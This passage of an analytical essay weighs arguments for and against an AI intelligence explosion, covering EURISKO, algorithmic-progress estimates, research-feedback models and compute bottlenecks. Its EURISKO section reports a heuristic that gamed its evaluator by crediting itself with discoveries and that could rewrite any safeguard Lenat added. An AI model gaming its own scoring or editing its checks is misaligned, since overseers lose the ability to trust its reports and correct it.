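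He has also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes. Suppose each token has a probability e of introducing an error that can't be corrected. An answer of n tokens then avoids such errors with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 5,000. But a system that runs its code and reads the error message often does correct its mistakes. Even without correction, the length at which half of all answers fail is about 0.69/e, so it doubles whenever e halves. The argument implies a fixed limit only if the error rate stops falling, and the growth in time horizons that METR has measured suggests that errors have become rarer or easier to correct.

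The amount of data that language models need is better evidence for LeCun's view. A child learns to speak from perhaps tens of millions of words, while developers train large models on trillions. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better in recent years at learning from a given amount of data. He thinks they have improved mostly because developers have given them more and better data. If he is right, a company could keep improving its models without making them better learners. The models might then remain weak wherever data is scarce, as it is for research no one has done yet.

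Still, a language model might help find the right kind of system without being one. LeCun's claim rules out an intelligence explosion only if language models also can't do the research that leads to their replacement. His argument about learning from text supports the idea that they can't only indirectly, at best.

### A threshold of understanding

The threshold claim starts from the fact that most possible changes to a working program make it worse. A system without an engineer's foresight has to test changes blindly, which is practical only when one edit is enough. If an improvement needs five coordinated edits with a hundred options for each, there are 10 billion combinations, and trying them all at one a second would take more than 300 years. A system with general understanding can also use a principle learned from one part of a program to help with the rest. In Yudkowsky's comparison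 with a chain reaction, each improvement sets off further improvements, and such understanding could raise the number set off by each one from below one to above one.

One objection is that human researchers have made rapid progress without this understanding. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes that progress to a tight loop in which developers train systems directly on the scores they use to judge them. Performance can then rise without a mature theory of why the methods work.

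A defender of the threshold can reply that engineers understand a lot even without a theory. They can read an error message, guess its cause and tell a promising experiment from a pointless one. This is a good reply, but it weakens the case for a threshold, because if partial understanding is enough, a system's ability to improve itself may rise gradually with its programming skill.

### EURISKO

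The classic test case is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford University into the early 1980s. Its predecessor, AM (Automated Mathematician), explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, which Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* calls "compiled hindsight". One heuristic was to make a more general version of any concept that had few examples. Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) reports that AM started with 115 concepts about sets and reached arithmetic, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. After about 200 discoveries its progress slowed, and the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* attributes this to AM's inability to find new heuristics for the fields it had reached.

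EURISKO stored its heuristics and its concepts in the same format, as sets of labelled slots, so a heuristic could edit other heuristics as well as concepts. A heuristic's slots held its conditions, its actions, a record of its performance and a score for its worth.

Lenat (1983) gives an example in *EURISKO*. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, which triggered a rule that successful operations are worth generalizing. H12's test for possible relevance joined its conditions with "and", so another heuristic made a copy that used "or" instead. The copy passed the test much more often but was useful in no additional cases. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It applied these rules only some of the time, tracked their results, and eventually kept two.

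For years, edits of this kind almost always produced useless rules. Each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, and a blind change to a large block usually breaks it. Lenat's group gradually divided the blocks among many specialized slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. A high proportion of the edits then began to work. Lenat realized that AM had succeeded largely because very short programs in Lisp, the language he used, often correspond to sensible mathematical ideas. EURISKO later defined some new kinds of slot itself, but people did much of the redesign that got it working.

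EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered 146 concepts about the game by hand and supplied a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO altered this fleet, simulated battles, and turned the differences between winning and losing fleets into rules that guided later alterations. Its fleet for the 1981 national championship had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships and destroyed all 20 of the enemy's.

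EURISKO's fleet won the tournament. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and the program won again with a fast fleet that had no armour. A heuristic from the first year, that the best choice is usually nearly but not quite extreme, helped it design a key ship the next year. Skill from one round of improvement had carried over to the next, though only within one game. Lenat told Johnson that he then withdrew because the organizers had threatened to end the tournaments if he won a third time.

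Lenat thought he deserved about 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO about 40%, and that neither could have won alone. During the program's 1,300 hours of running, he went through its results about every twelve hours, or roughly a hundred times, deleting heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarding those he liked. He also acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes, not principles of naval design. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

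A heuristic in EURISKO called H59 soon had a worth of 999 out of a possible 1,000, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics could edit the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he had to put a small part of the program beyond their reach. The evaluator became more reliable only because a person noticed the fault and limited what the program could change about itself.

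EURISKO never came close to an explosion. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat also let the program edit its own control code to improve it, but he reported that this "always resulted in bugs". He blamed an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning, and that explanation is very close to the threshold claim.

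Haase (1987), who partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO, explains such stalls differently in *Discovery Systems*. He argues that a discovery program must be able to use its new concepts to make further discoveries. A program that starts with 100 concepts and can combine only those, in pairs, has at most 10,000 combinations to explore. If it can also combine the results, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with each cycle. AM's most important step, from sets to numbers, came from a heuristic that could not work on the concepts it produced, so AM used it only once.

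In both accounts, EURISKO stalled because it lacked something specific, and the success of shorter slots suggests that a program's ability to edit itself can improve gradually. This makes a sharp threshold less likely, but one program is limited evidence. The evidence is also hard to check because Lenat never released the source code, as *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* points out. The same post mentions Yudkowsky's worry that rebuilding EURISKO could be dangerous. Someone who expects an explosion above a threshold can see a stalled program as one that came close to it. Language models know far more about programming than EURISKO did, so its failure is weak evidence about what they can do.

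### A few large advances or many small ones

The new-ideas claim is easier to test, because it predicts that a few innovations account for most past progress. Some histories of AI support it. According to *AI Generations* (2025), progress in the field's early decades depended more on conceptual breakthroughs than on data or computing power. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and expects another age of research from 2026.

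An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the contributions of individual innovations. The researchers ran ablations, changing one component of a small modern network at a time, such as its way of encoding word order, and measuring how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the changes together produced only 7.9 because their benefits overlap. Adding published estimates for three untested improvements raised the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

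Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training networks of different sizes. Before 2017, the leading language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The transformer, which replaced them, relates all the words in a passage to one another directly. They found that the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for a transformer and C^−0.067 for an LSTM, where C is the computation used in training. By these formulas, halving that part of the loss takes about 1,700 times as much computation for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. Reverting several newer components of a modern transformer barely changed its exponent, so those refinements made little difference to how well it scales.

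Extending these curves to the computation used for large models in 2023 gives the following totals. The gains multiply, so the shares are calculated from their logarithms.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Smaller improvements together | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

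These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, whose largest network had 29 million weights. The 2023 figure assumes tens of thousands of times as much computation as they used. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, the total ranges from 485 to about 36,000, even when the curves are made to match the measured loss at small scale. The two large changes still account for most of the total across that range. The gap between 3,360 and 22,000, a factor of 6.5, is also unexplained. If small improvements produced all of it, the share of the two large changes would fall from 88% to about 72%.

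Only part of the 88% is evidence for rare new ideas. The better balance between network size and data came from correcting a training recipe, and its effect was large because developers were spending so much on computation. That leaves the transformer as the only example, though its effect was very large.

Better data may have mattered as much as better networks since then. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared changes in model design with changes in training data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the more recent OLMo-2 for design and over a similar period for data. The data changes helped more, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most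 software progress might come from data quality, but warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the work of improving data is filtering text, and a program can do part of that by training a classifier to predict which texts will help.

Older evidence seems to favour small steps. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a 2013 review in which Katja Grace found mostly incremental improvements, forming fairly smooth curves over the years, in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. But a smooth curve can also come from applying one idea with more and more computation. Gundlach and colleagues show this by training identical transformer designs on increasing amounts of computation. The transformers' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM,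 even though their design stays the same, but doesn't rise at all relative to a simpler transformer.

The dependence on scale also makes some large advances hard to recognize. Under the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, changing the balance between network size and data gives almost no benefit at 10^19 operations, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, and about 18 at 10^24. An automatic search that tested this change only at the smallest scale would have measured too little benefit to keep it. The transformer would have been easier to spot, since it was already ahead in the small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may do worse at small scale and better at large scale, and these would be even harder to find.

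Even a successful search for better algorithms might not bring fast progress. In an extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms improve AI only to the extent that there is enough training computation to use them. Suppose an automated laboratory found algorithms that needed a hundred times as much computation to deliver their full benefit. If training computation kept growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, it would take a little over three years to reach that level. If most large advances need this much more computation, software alone is less likely to produce an explosion, even if AI systems are good at having new ideas.

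### How researchers arrived at the transformer

The main reply to the claim that new ideas are needed is that a leap often looks like many small steps added together once someone traces its history. In 2014, a typical neural translation system used two recurrent networks. One read a sentence and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the other wrote the translation from that list. This worked poorly for long sentences, so Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called attention. Before each new word, the system scores every position in the original sentence, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information stored there. If the weights for a three-word sentence are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the next word of the translation depends mostly on the first word of the original.

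By 2016, researchers had also used attention within a single text, so that a model's representation of each word could depend on the others, and one model for comparing sentences did not use recurrence. Shortcuts between layers, which make deep networks easier to train, came from image recognition. In May 2017, a team at Facebook published a translation model without recurrence that explicitly marked the position of each word. A month later, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google combined attention, shortcuts and position markers in the transformer.

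Most of these steps were modest, and researchers could justify them with better results on the problem they were working on. This is good evidence that a sequence of small advances can lead to a new architecture, but weaker evidence that a system could get there by editing one design and keeping whatever raises its score. Deleting only the recurrence from the 2014 translation system would have removed most of its information about word order and probably made its translations worse. Removing recurrence helped only in combination with other parts, which people had developed for other purposes and published.

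Unlike EURISKO, a language model that has learned from the research literature can draw on such parts too. But the history of a success leaves out the dead ends, so we can't learn from it how many other combinations of similar size would have looked just as promising in 2016 and failed.

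## The case that each improvement is harder to find than the last

Even if AI systems could make every kind of advance themselves, including one as important as the transformer, progress would still slow down if research got harder faster than the systems got better at it. For example, if each advance took twice as much research as the last and made the systems only 50% faster at research, the wait for the next one would grow by a third every time.

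### Chollet on minds and science

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, argued for this view in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that a mind can't become arbitrarily intelligent by redesigning itself, because intelligence always depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up outside human culture can't acquire language later. People with exceptional IQs don't have proportionally exceptional power over their circumstances. He thinks most human intelligence lies in books, computers and institutions, so better brains would change the pace of progress no more than earlier tools did.

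Yudkowsky answers the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agrees that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but points out that the amount could be small. The program AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days, and surpassed everything people had learned about Go. He also thinks the range of human ability is a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same design. It would be a mistake to infer that no human can build a rocket because the smartest chimpanzee can't.

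The Go example is convincing for problems that a computer can simulate exactly. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because Go is such a problem. AI research is only partly like this. Its experiments also run on computers, but a large one can take months, and an AI that thinks faster still has to wait for the result.

Chollet's other argument is about science as a whole, and he made it at greater length in an earlier blog post, *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012). He observes that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, and that computers became about a million times faster after 1960. Yet he judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He concludes that exponentially growing effort produces roughly linear progress, because the people who enter a field first make the discoveries that are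 both important and easy.

Chollet illustrates the diminishing returns to research with a simulated field of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random required effort between 0 and 100. Researchers work one at a time, and each makes the most important set of remaining discoveries possible with 100 units of effort. On average, the first contributes 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet treats this decline as exponential in his model of a self-improving AI. Each discovery speeds up the AI's later research, but discoveries shrink in importance by a constant factor, so the AI's total knowledge approaches a ceiling. Its research speed then levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, and progress falls towards zero.

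The simulation doesn't support that assumption. A fall of 61% followed by one of 21% is not exponential. It is much closer to a rule in which total progress grows with the square root of total effort, which would give 801, 332 and 255. Under that rule, an AI whose research speed rises in proportion to its knowledge would progress at a constant speed until the field began to run out of discoveries, so its progress would neither explode nor stagnate early. Chollet tells readers to treat the model as something they read on a random blog.

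Yudkowsky accepts that recent scientific progress has not sped up, but he blames bureaucracy and the need to teach every new brain from scratch, neither of which would necessarily affect an AI. He rejects Chollet's broader claim that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential growth in practice, citing the growth of the world economy. That is a fair counterexample, but the economy grew with the help of more people and more machines, so we can't infer from its history what happens when outside inputs stay fixed.

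### Rising research costs

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examines how much growth an intelligence explosion needs. He calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take 20. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousandfold increase after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and asks for equally strong evidence, especially that rapid growth would last. A famous 1960 extrapolation of population growth gave an infinite number of people by 2026, but forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

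One reply is that an intelligence explosion can be much smaller than the one Thorstad attacks. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which defends the hypothesis against recent philosophical critics, argues that a weak version of it is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong version and much easier to support. This answers the objection to infinite or thousandfold growth, but a defender of the weak version still has to explain why progress would speed up at all.

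Thorstad's reasons for doubt include the difficulty of finding new ideas, which he compares to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. His most relevant example is semiconductors. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that research productivity in that field fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept pace with Moore's law, doubling in capacity about every two years, only because the industry put vastly more labour and money into research.

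This is good evidence that ideas became harder to find, but weaker evidence against a feedback loop. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years, and an eighteen-fold increase in research was enough to keep up that pace. If research effort had grown in proportion to chip capacity, progress would have accelerated enormously.

A faster chip doesn't create another chip designer. AI software might be different, because if an AI system can do research, an improvement that halves the computing power it needs lets the same chips run twice as many copies of it. Judging whether an intelligence explosion could happen therefore requires estimating both how quickly research productivity falls and how much each improvement adds to the research effort behind the next one.

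### When the loop speeds up

Economists measure such effects with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, with everything else fixed. If having 1% more researchers leads to 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the number of researchers leads to about 41% more discoveries.

In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, the level of algorithmic efficiency, A, affects the rate of new discoveries in two ways. Existing algorithms can directly make new ones easier or harder to find. They also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems make more discoveries. Suppose that a 1% rise in A makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that each 1% of capability brings 0.8% more discoveries. The route through capability then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Adding the direct effect gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

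direct effect + (algorithms to capability × capability to discoveries) > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the rate of discovery divided by A. When A rises by 1%, the growth rate rises only if the rate of discovery rises by more than 1%. The sum on the left is the exponent p in the growth equation, split into parts that researchers can try to measure.

| | Fading loop | Accelerating loop |
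|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Algorithms to capability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Capability to discoveries | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Total | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Growth rate at the start | 10% a year | 10% a year |
| Growth rate after A doubles | 8.7% | 11.5% |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | 2.5% | 40% |

These illustrative numbers show how a loop can look impressive while it fades. After ten doublings of A in the fading case, discoveries come 256 times as fast as at the start, but A is 1,024 times as high, so each discovery raises it by a smaller percentage than before.

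Elasticities can also fall during an acceleration and end it. Suppose that training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, training still costs half what it did before, so the acceleration ends. Other parts of training have a natural limit. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

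Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by METR that fits this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, a task on which human programmers also compete. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The experiment covers one task, and the estimate of the agents' returns came from a single run, but it directly compares how quickly returns diminish for people and AI systems.

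### The calibration: 15% needed, 9% estimated

To apply their condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three terms that must exceed 1:

1. The return to research, which is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows compared with research effort.
2. The response of research effort to AI capability.
3. The response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

The return to research is lower when new ideas are harder to find, so it includes the direct effect. For semiconductors it was about 5, because capacity doubled 21.5 times while research effort doubled a little over four times. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. Their measure of effort combines human researchers with the computing power used for experiments and for running AI researchers.

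The other two terms require a measure of capability, for which Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, which produces the index, gives each AI model a single score by fitting a statistical model to results from many benchmarks. This estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model at the same time. Averaging the results would not work, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and most AI models have been tested on only some of them. With the ECI, two AI models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so Cunningham and colleagues measure gains in points rather than percentages.

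Across models, each doubling of training computation is associated with about 4.5 more ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort. That requires roughly 15% more research effort per point, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic about 15% more productive at research.

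They estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point. Their baseline is February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, a coding agent, and studies had not clearly established that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by about 48%, short of the 100% the loop needs.

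Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It comes from a survey in which people judged their own productivity, and their work is only one input to research. The survey is also from the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model's score. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR considers a twofold gain a plausible minimum. If the true gain was twofold, the gain per point falls to about 4%.

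The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates that differ widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated for several of these estimates, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | 0.83 | 18% |
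| 3× a year | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5× a year | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× a year | 2.10 | 7% |

The lowest estimate covers only the first stage of training at large scale, while the highest covers every stage. Under the highest estimate, an actual gain of 9% would be enough to meet the threshold. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

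The calculation also treats better algorithms as equivalent to more training computation. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage depends on scale, so capability may rise less than calculated if computing power stays fixed.

The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the current figure could be higher. For example, gains of 3% per point over the first eight points and about 14% over the next eight would give the same average. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and they say the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but they don't rule out that it will be soon.

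### A weak loop now and a strong loop later

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He credits his chart of the loop's strength to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their figures imply that it needs to be only about 1.8 times stronger. With the rest of their calibration unchanged, a shortfall of five to ten times would mean that AI multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 ECI points. The disagreement could therefore be largely about how much AI speeds up research. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

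Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more favourable conclusion in their 2025 report for Forethought on whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion. Like Chan and colleagues, they start from a company where AI already does all the research, so the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency. Whether progress accelerates then depends only on the return to research. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their range for this return as 1 to 4. Other central estimates include 0.83 for chess programs and 1.89 for language models.

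Naam's estimate and that of Cunningham and colleagues can both be right, since his is based on current data and theirs describes a laboratory that doesn't exist yet. The feedback loop may be far too weak to cause an intelligence explosion while people do most of the research, but become strong enough once AI does all of it. Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, the return to research is 1, so a fully automated laboratory would be almost exactly at the threshold. The more important disagreement is about whether the return would stay that high and whether AI can take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

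Tadepalli addresses both issues in a paper published in October 2026. He separately calibrates a different model, and his results don't update the figures of 15% and 9%. He objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, since these imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than a leading expert. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

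An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. In Tadepalli's baseline, unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about sixfold with half the tasks automated, and about 370-fold with 90% automated. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

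He estimates capability from METR's time horizons. By comparing these horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI can't yet do. This assumes that AI research has a similar mix of short and long tasks, and that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more computing power, which could not be relied on in an explosion driven by software alone.

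In his baseline, the return is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to exceed 1. At 1.07, each doubling of total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling the loop needs. The 95% intervals for both returns extend well below 1. When he draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurs in 49% of 200,000 draws, but he says this share is not a probability. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of draws. Knowing how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

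The 15% threshold from Cunningham and colleagues tests whether AI progress sustains its own acceleration now. Tadepalli's conditions also differ in timing, since they determine whether it would eventually do so if recent trends in automation and efficiency continued. Even if AI progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration, it might later.

### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers, but leaves out the computing power they need for experiments. Suppose AI gave a laboratory a hundred times as much research labour, but the laboratory had no more chips for experiments. The extra researchers could design better experiments and choose among them more carefully. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large test run, most of them would be waiting for chips. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who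 thought a thousand times faster might make AI progress 50 times faster.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power by estimating the elasticity of substitution between them. This is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing power to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If it is above 1, abundant labour can keep making up for scarce chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. In their model, a software-only explosion in the below-1 case would require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one without AI. They consider this fairly implausible.

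One study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. Measuring computing power in raw operations gave an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could easily replace chips. Measuring it by how many experiments close to the size of the largest models a company could run gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

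The answers are opposite because operations became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Suppose an operation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run becomes a hundred times bigger. An experiment one-tenth the size of the largest run then costs ten times as much as before. Over the period Whitfill and Wu studied, the companies spent a falling share of their research budgets on wages and a rising share on computing power. If they were buying operations, they switched to an input that had become cheaper, which suggests that it can replace labour. If they were buying experiments, they spent more on an input whose price had risen faster than wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

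The data are too weak to choose between these explanations with confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they set it at one-third of training computing power for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that it could make the estimate based on experiments badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs took only 10% of R&D computing power and experiments took the rest. Using a different constant ratio would not change the elasticity, but nobody has shown that the ratio was constant.

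The estimate based on raw operations isn't stable either. It drops to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every test, but 0.89 is below the critical threshold of 1. They also point out that if raw operations were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the elasticity, yet the elasticity changed completely. This favours the more pessimistic analysis, although that analysis relies on worse data.

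Even under that analysis, AI systems could ease the shortage by becoming better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, since the same chips would then support more useful experiments. This approach could still easily miss some advances, such as the better balance between network size and data. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past research may have favoured algorithms for large training runs because companies expected to have more computing power every year. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, and historical data don't show how many of those there are to find.

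A more direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but expect it to be expensive, so they suggest a cheaper version in which AI agents supply the labour.

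## Does step-by-step search get stuck?

How much a laboratory can improve its AI with a fixed number of experiments depends partly on how it chooses what to test. The simplest method is to change one thing at a time and keep whatever scores better. If this keeps finding improvements, fast and cheap testing could improve AI a great deal. But the method may soon reach a design that no single change improves, and an AI system would then need another way to find better designs.

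### Hill climbing and the three switches

The usual name for this method is hill climbing, and it has four steps:

1. Score the present design.
2. Make a small change and score the result.
3. Keep the change if the score is higher, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until no small change raises the score.

The search has then reached a local optimum. In the same way, someone who always walks uphill in thick fog may end up on a low hill.

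Suppose a program has three switches and scores 5 when all are off. With one or two switches on it scores 4, and with all three on it scores 9. Hill climbing tries turning on each switch alone, gets a 4 every time, and stops at 5. Real code often behaves like this. To store dates in a new format, a programmer may have to change the code that writes them, the code that reads them and the code that sorts them. After only one or two of these changes, the program works worse than before.

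Three switches have only eight settings, so it's easy to try them all. But the three could be hidden among 100 switches, where flipping any of the other 97 breaks the program. There would then be 100 single changes, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and only one triple would reach 9. At five minutes a test, the single changes would take about eight hours to test and the triples about 18 months.

### Ways out of a local optimum

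One remedy is to restart from a random setting. With three switches, half of the eight possible starts lead to 9, because once two switches are on, turning on the third is an improvement. But if all 100 switches are set at random, the other 97 will all be right only about once in 10^29 attempts, and usually no single change improves a broken program. Restarts work when almost any starting point is usable, which is rarely true of software.

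A search can also keep a population of designs and combine parts of them, as genetic programming does. If one design has the first two switches on and another has the third, combining them gives a design that scores 9. But each design needs its own tests, and designs that score 5 tend to replace those that score 4 before the lower-scoring ones can be combined. Some programs therefore split the population into "islands" that evolve separately and exchange designs only occasionally.

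The problem becomes far easier if the intermediate steps don't lower the score. Suppose that having one or two of the right switches on scores 5, the same as having none on. A search that accepts equal scores can then drift between these settings until it happens to turn on all three. If it picks a switch at random for each test, this takes about 333 tests on average. But a large program has so many equivalent versions that a search can drift among them for a very long time, and it still can't get past a step that lowers the score.

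To get past a drop in score, a search has to keep some designs that are worse than its best one. If it keeps an archive of designs that score 4, the search in the example needs at most 297 tests: up to 100 to find one of the three switches, 99 for another and 98 for the last. This works only because a score of 4 distinguishes the right switches from the 97 that break the program. If every wrong switch also scored 4, the archive would fill up with useless designs and the search would again have to try combinations of three switches. A common method called MAP-Elites limits the archive by sorting designs according to features such as length and keeping the best of each kind, so a short program competes only with other short ones.

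Novelty search goes further by ignoring the score and keeping designs that behave differently from earlier ones. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested it on simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. A search that rewarded robots for ending up near the goal solved the hard maze in only 3 of 40 runs, because it kept robots that had reached a dead end. Novelty search solved it in 39. When the researchers opened the outer wall, novelty search failed in most runs too, since robots could keep doing something new by wandering farther from the maze. Someone also has to decide which differences in behaviour count, and for a program with millions of possible behaviours, that choice can matter as much as the score.

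### Why neural networks rarely have this problem

Gradient descent is also a form of local search, but it moves downhill, toward lower loss. Researchers long worried that it would get stuck in bad local optima, yet training usually succeeds even with billions of weights. One explanation is that when a network has many weights, its loss surface has very few points where every direction leads up.

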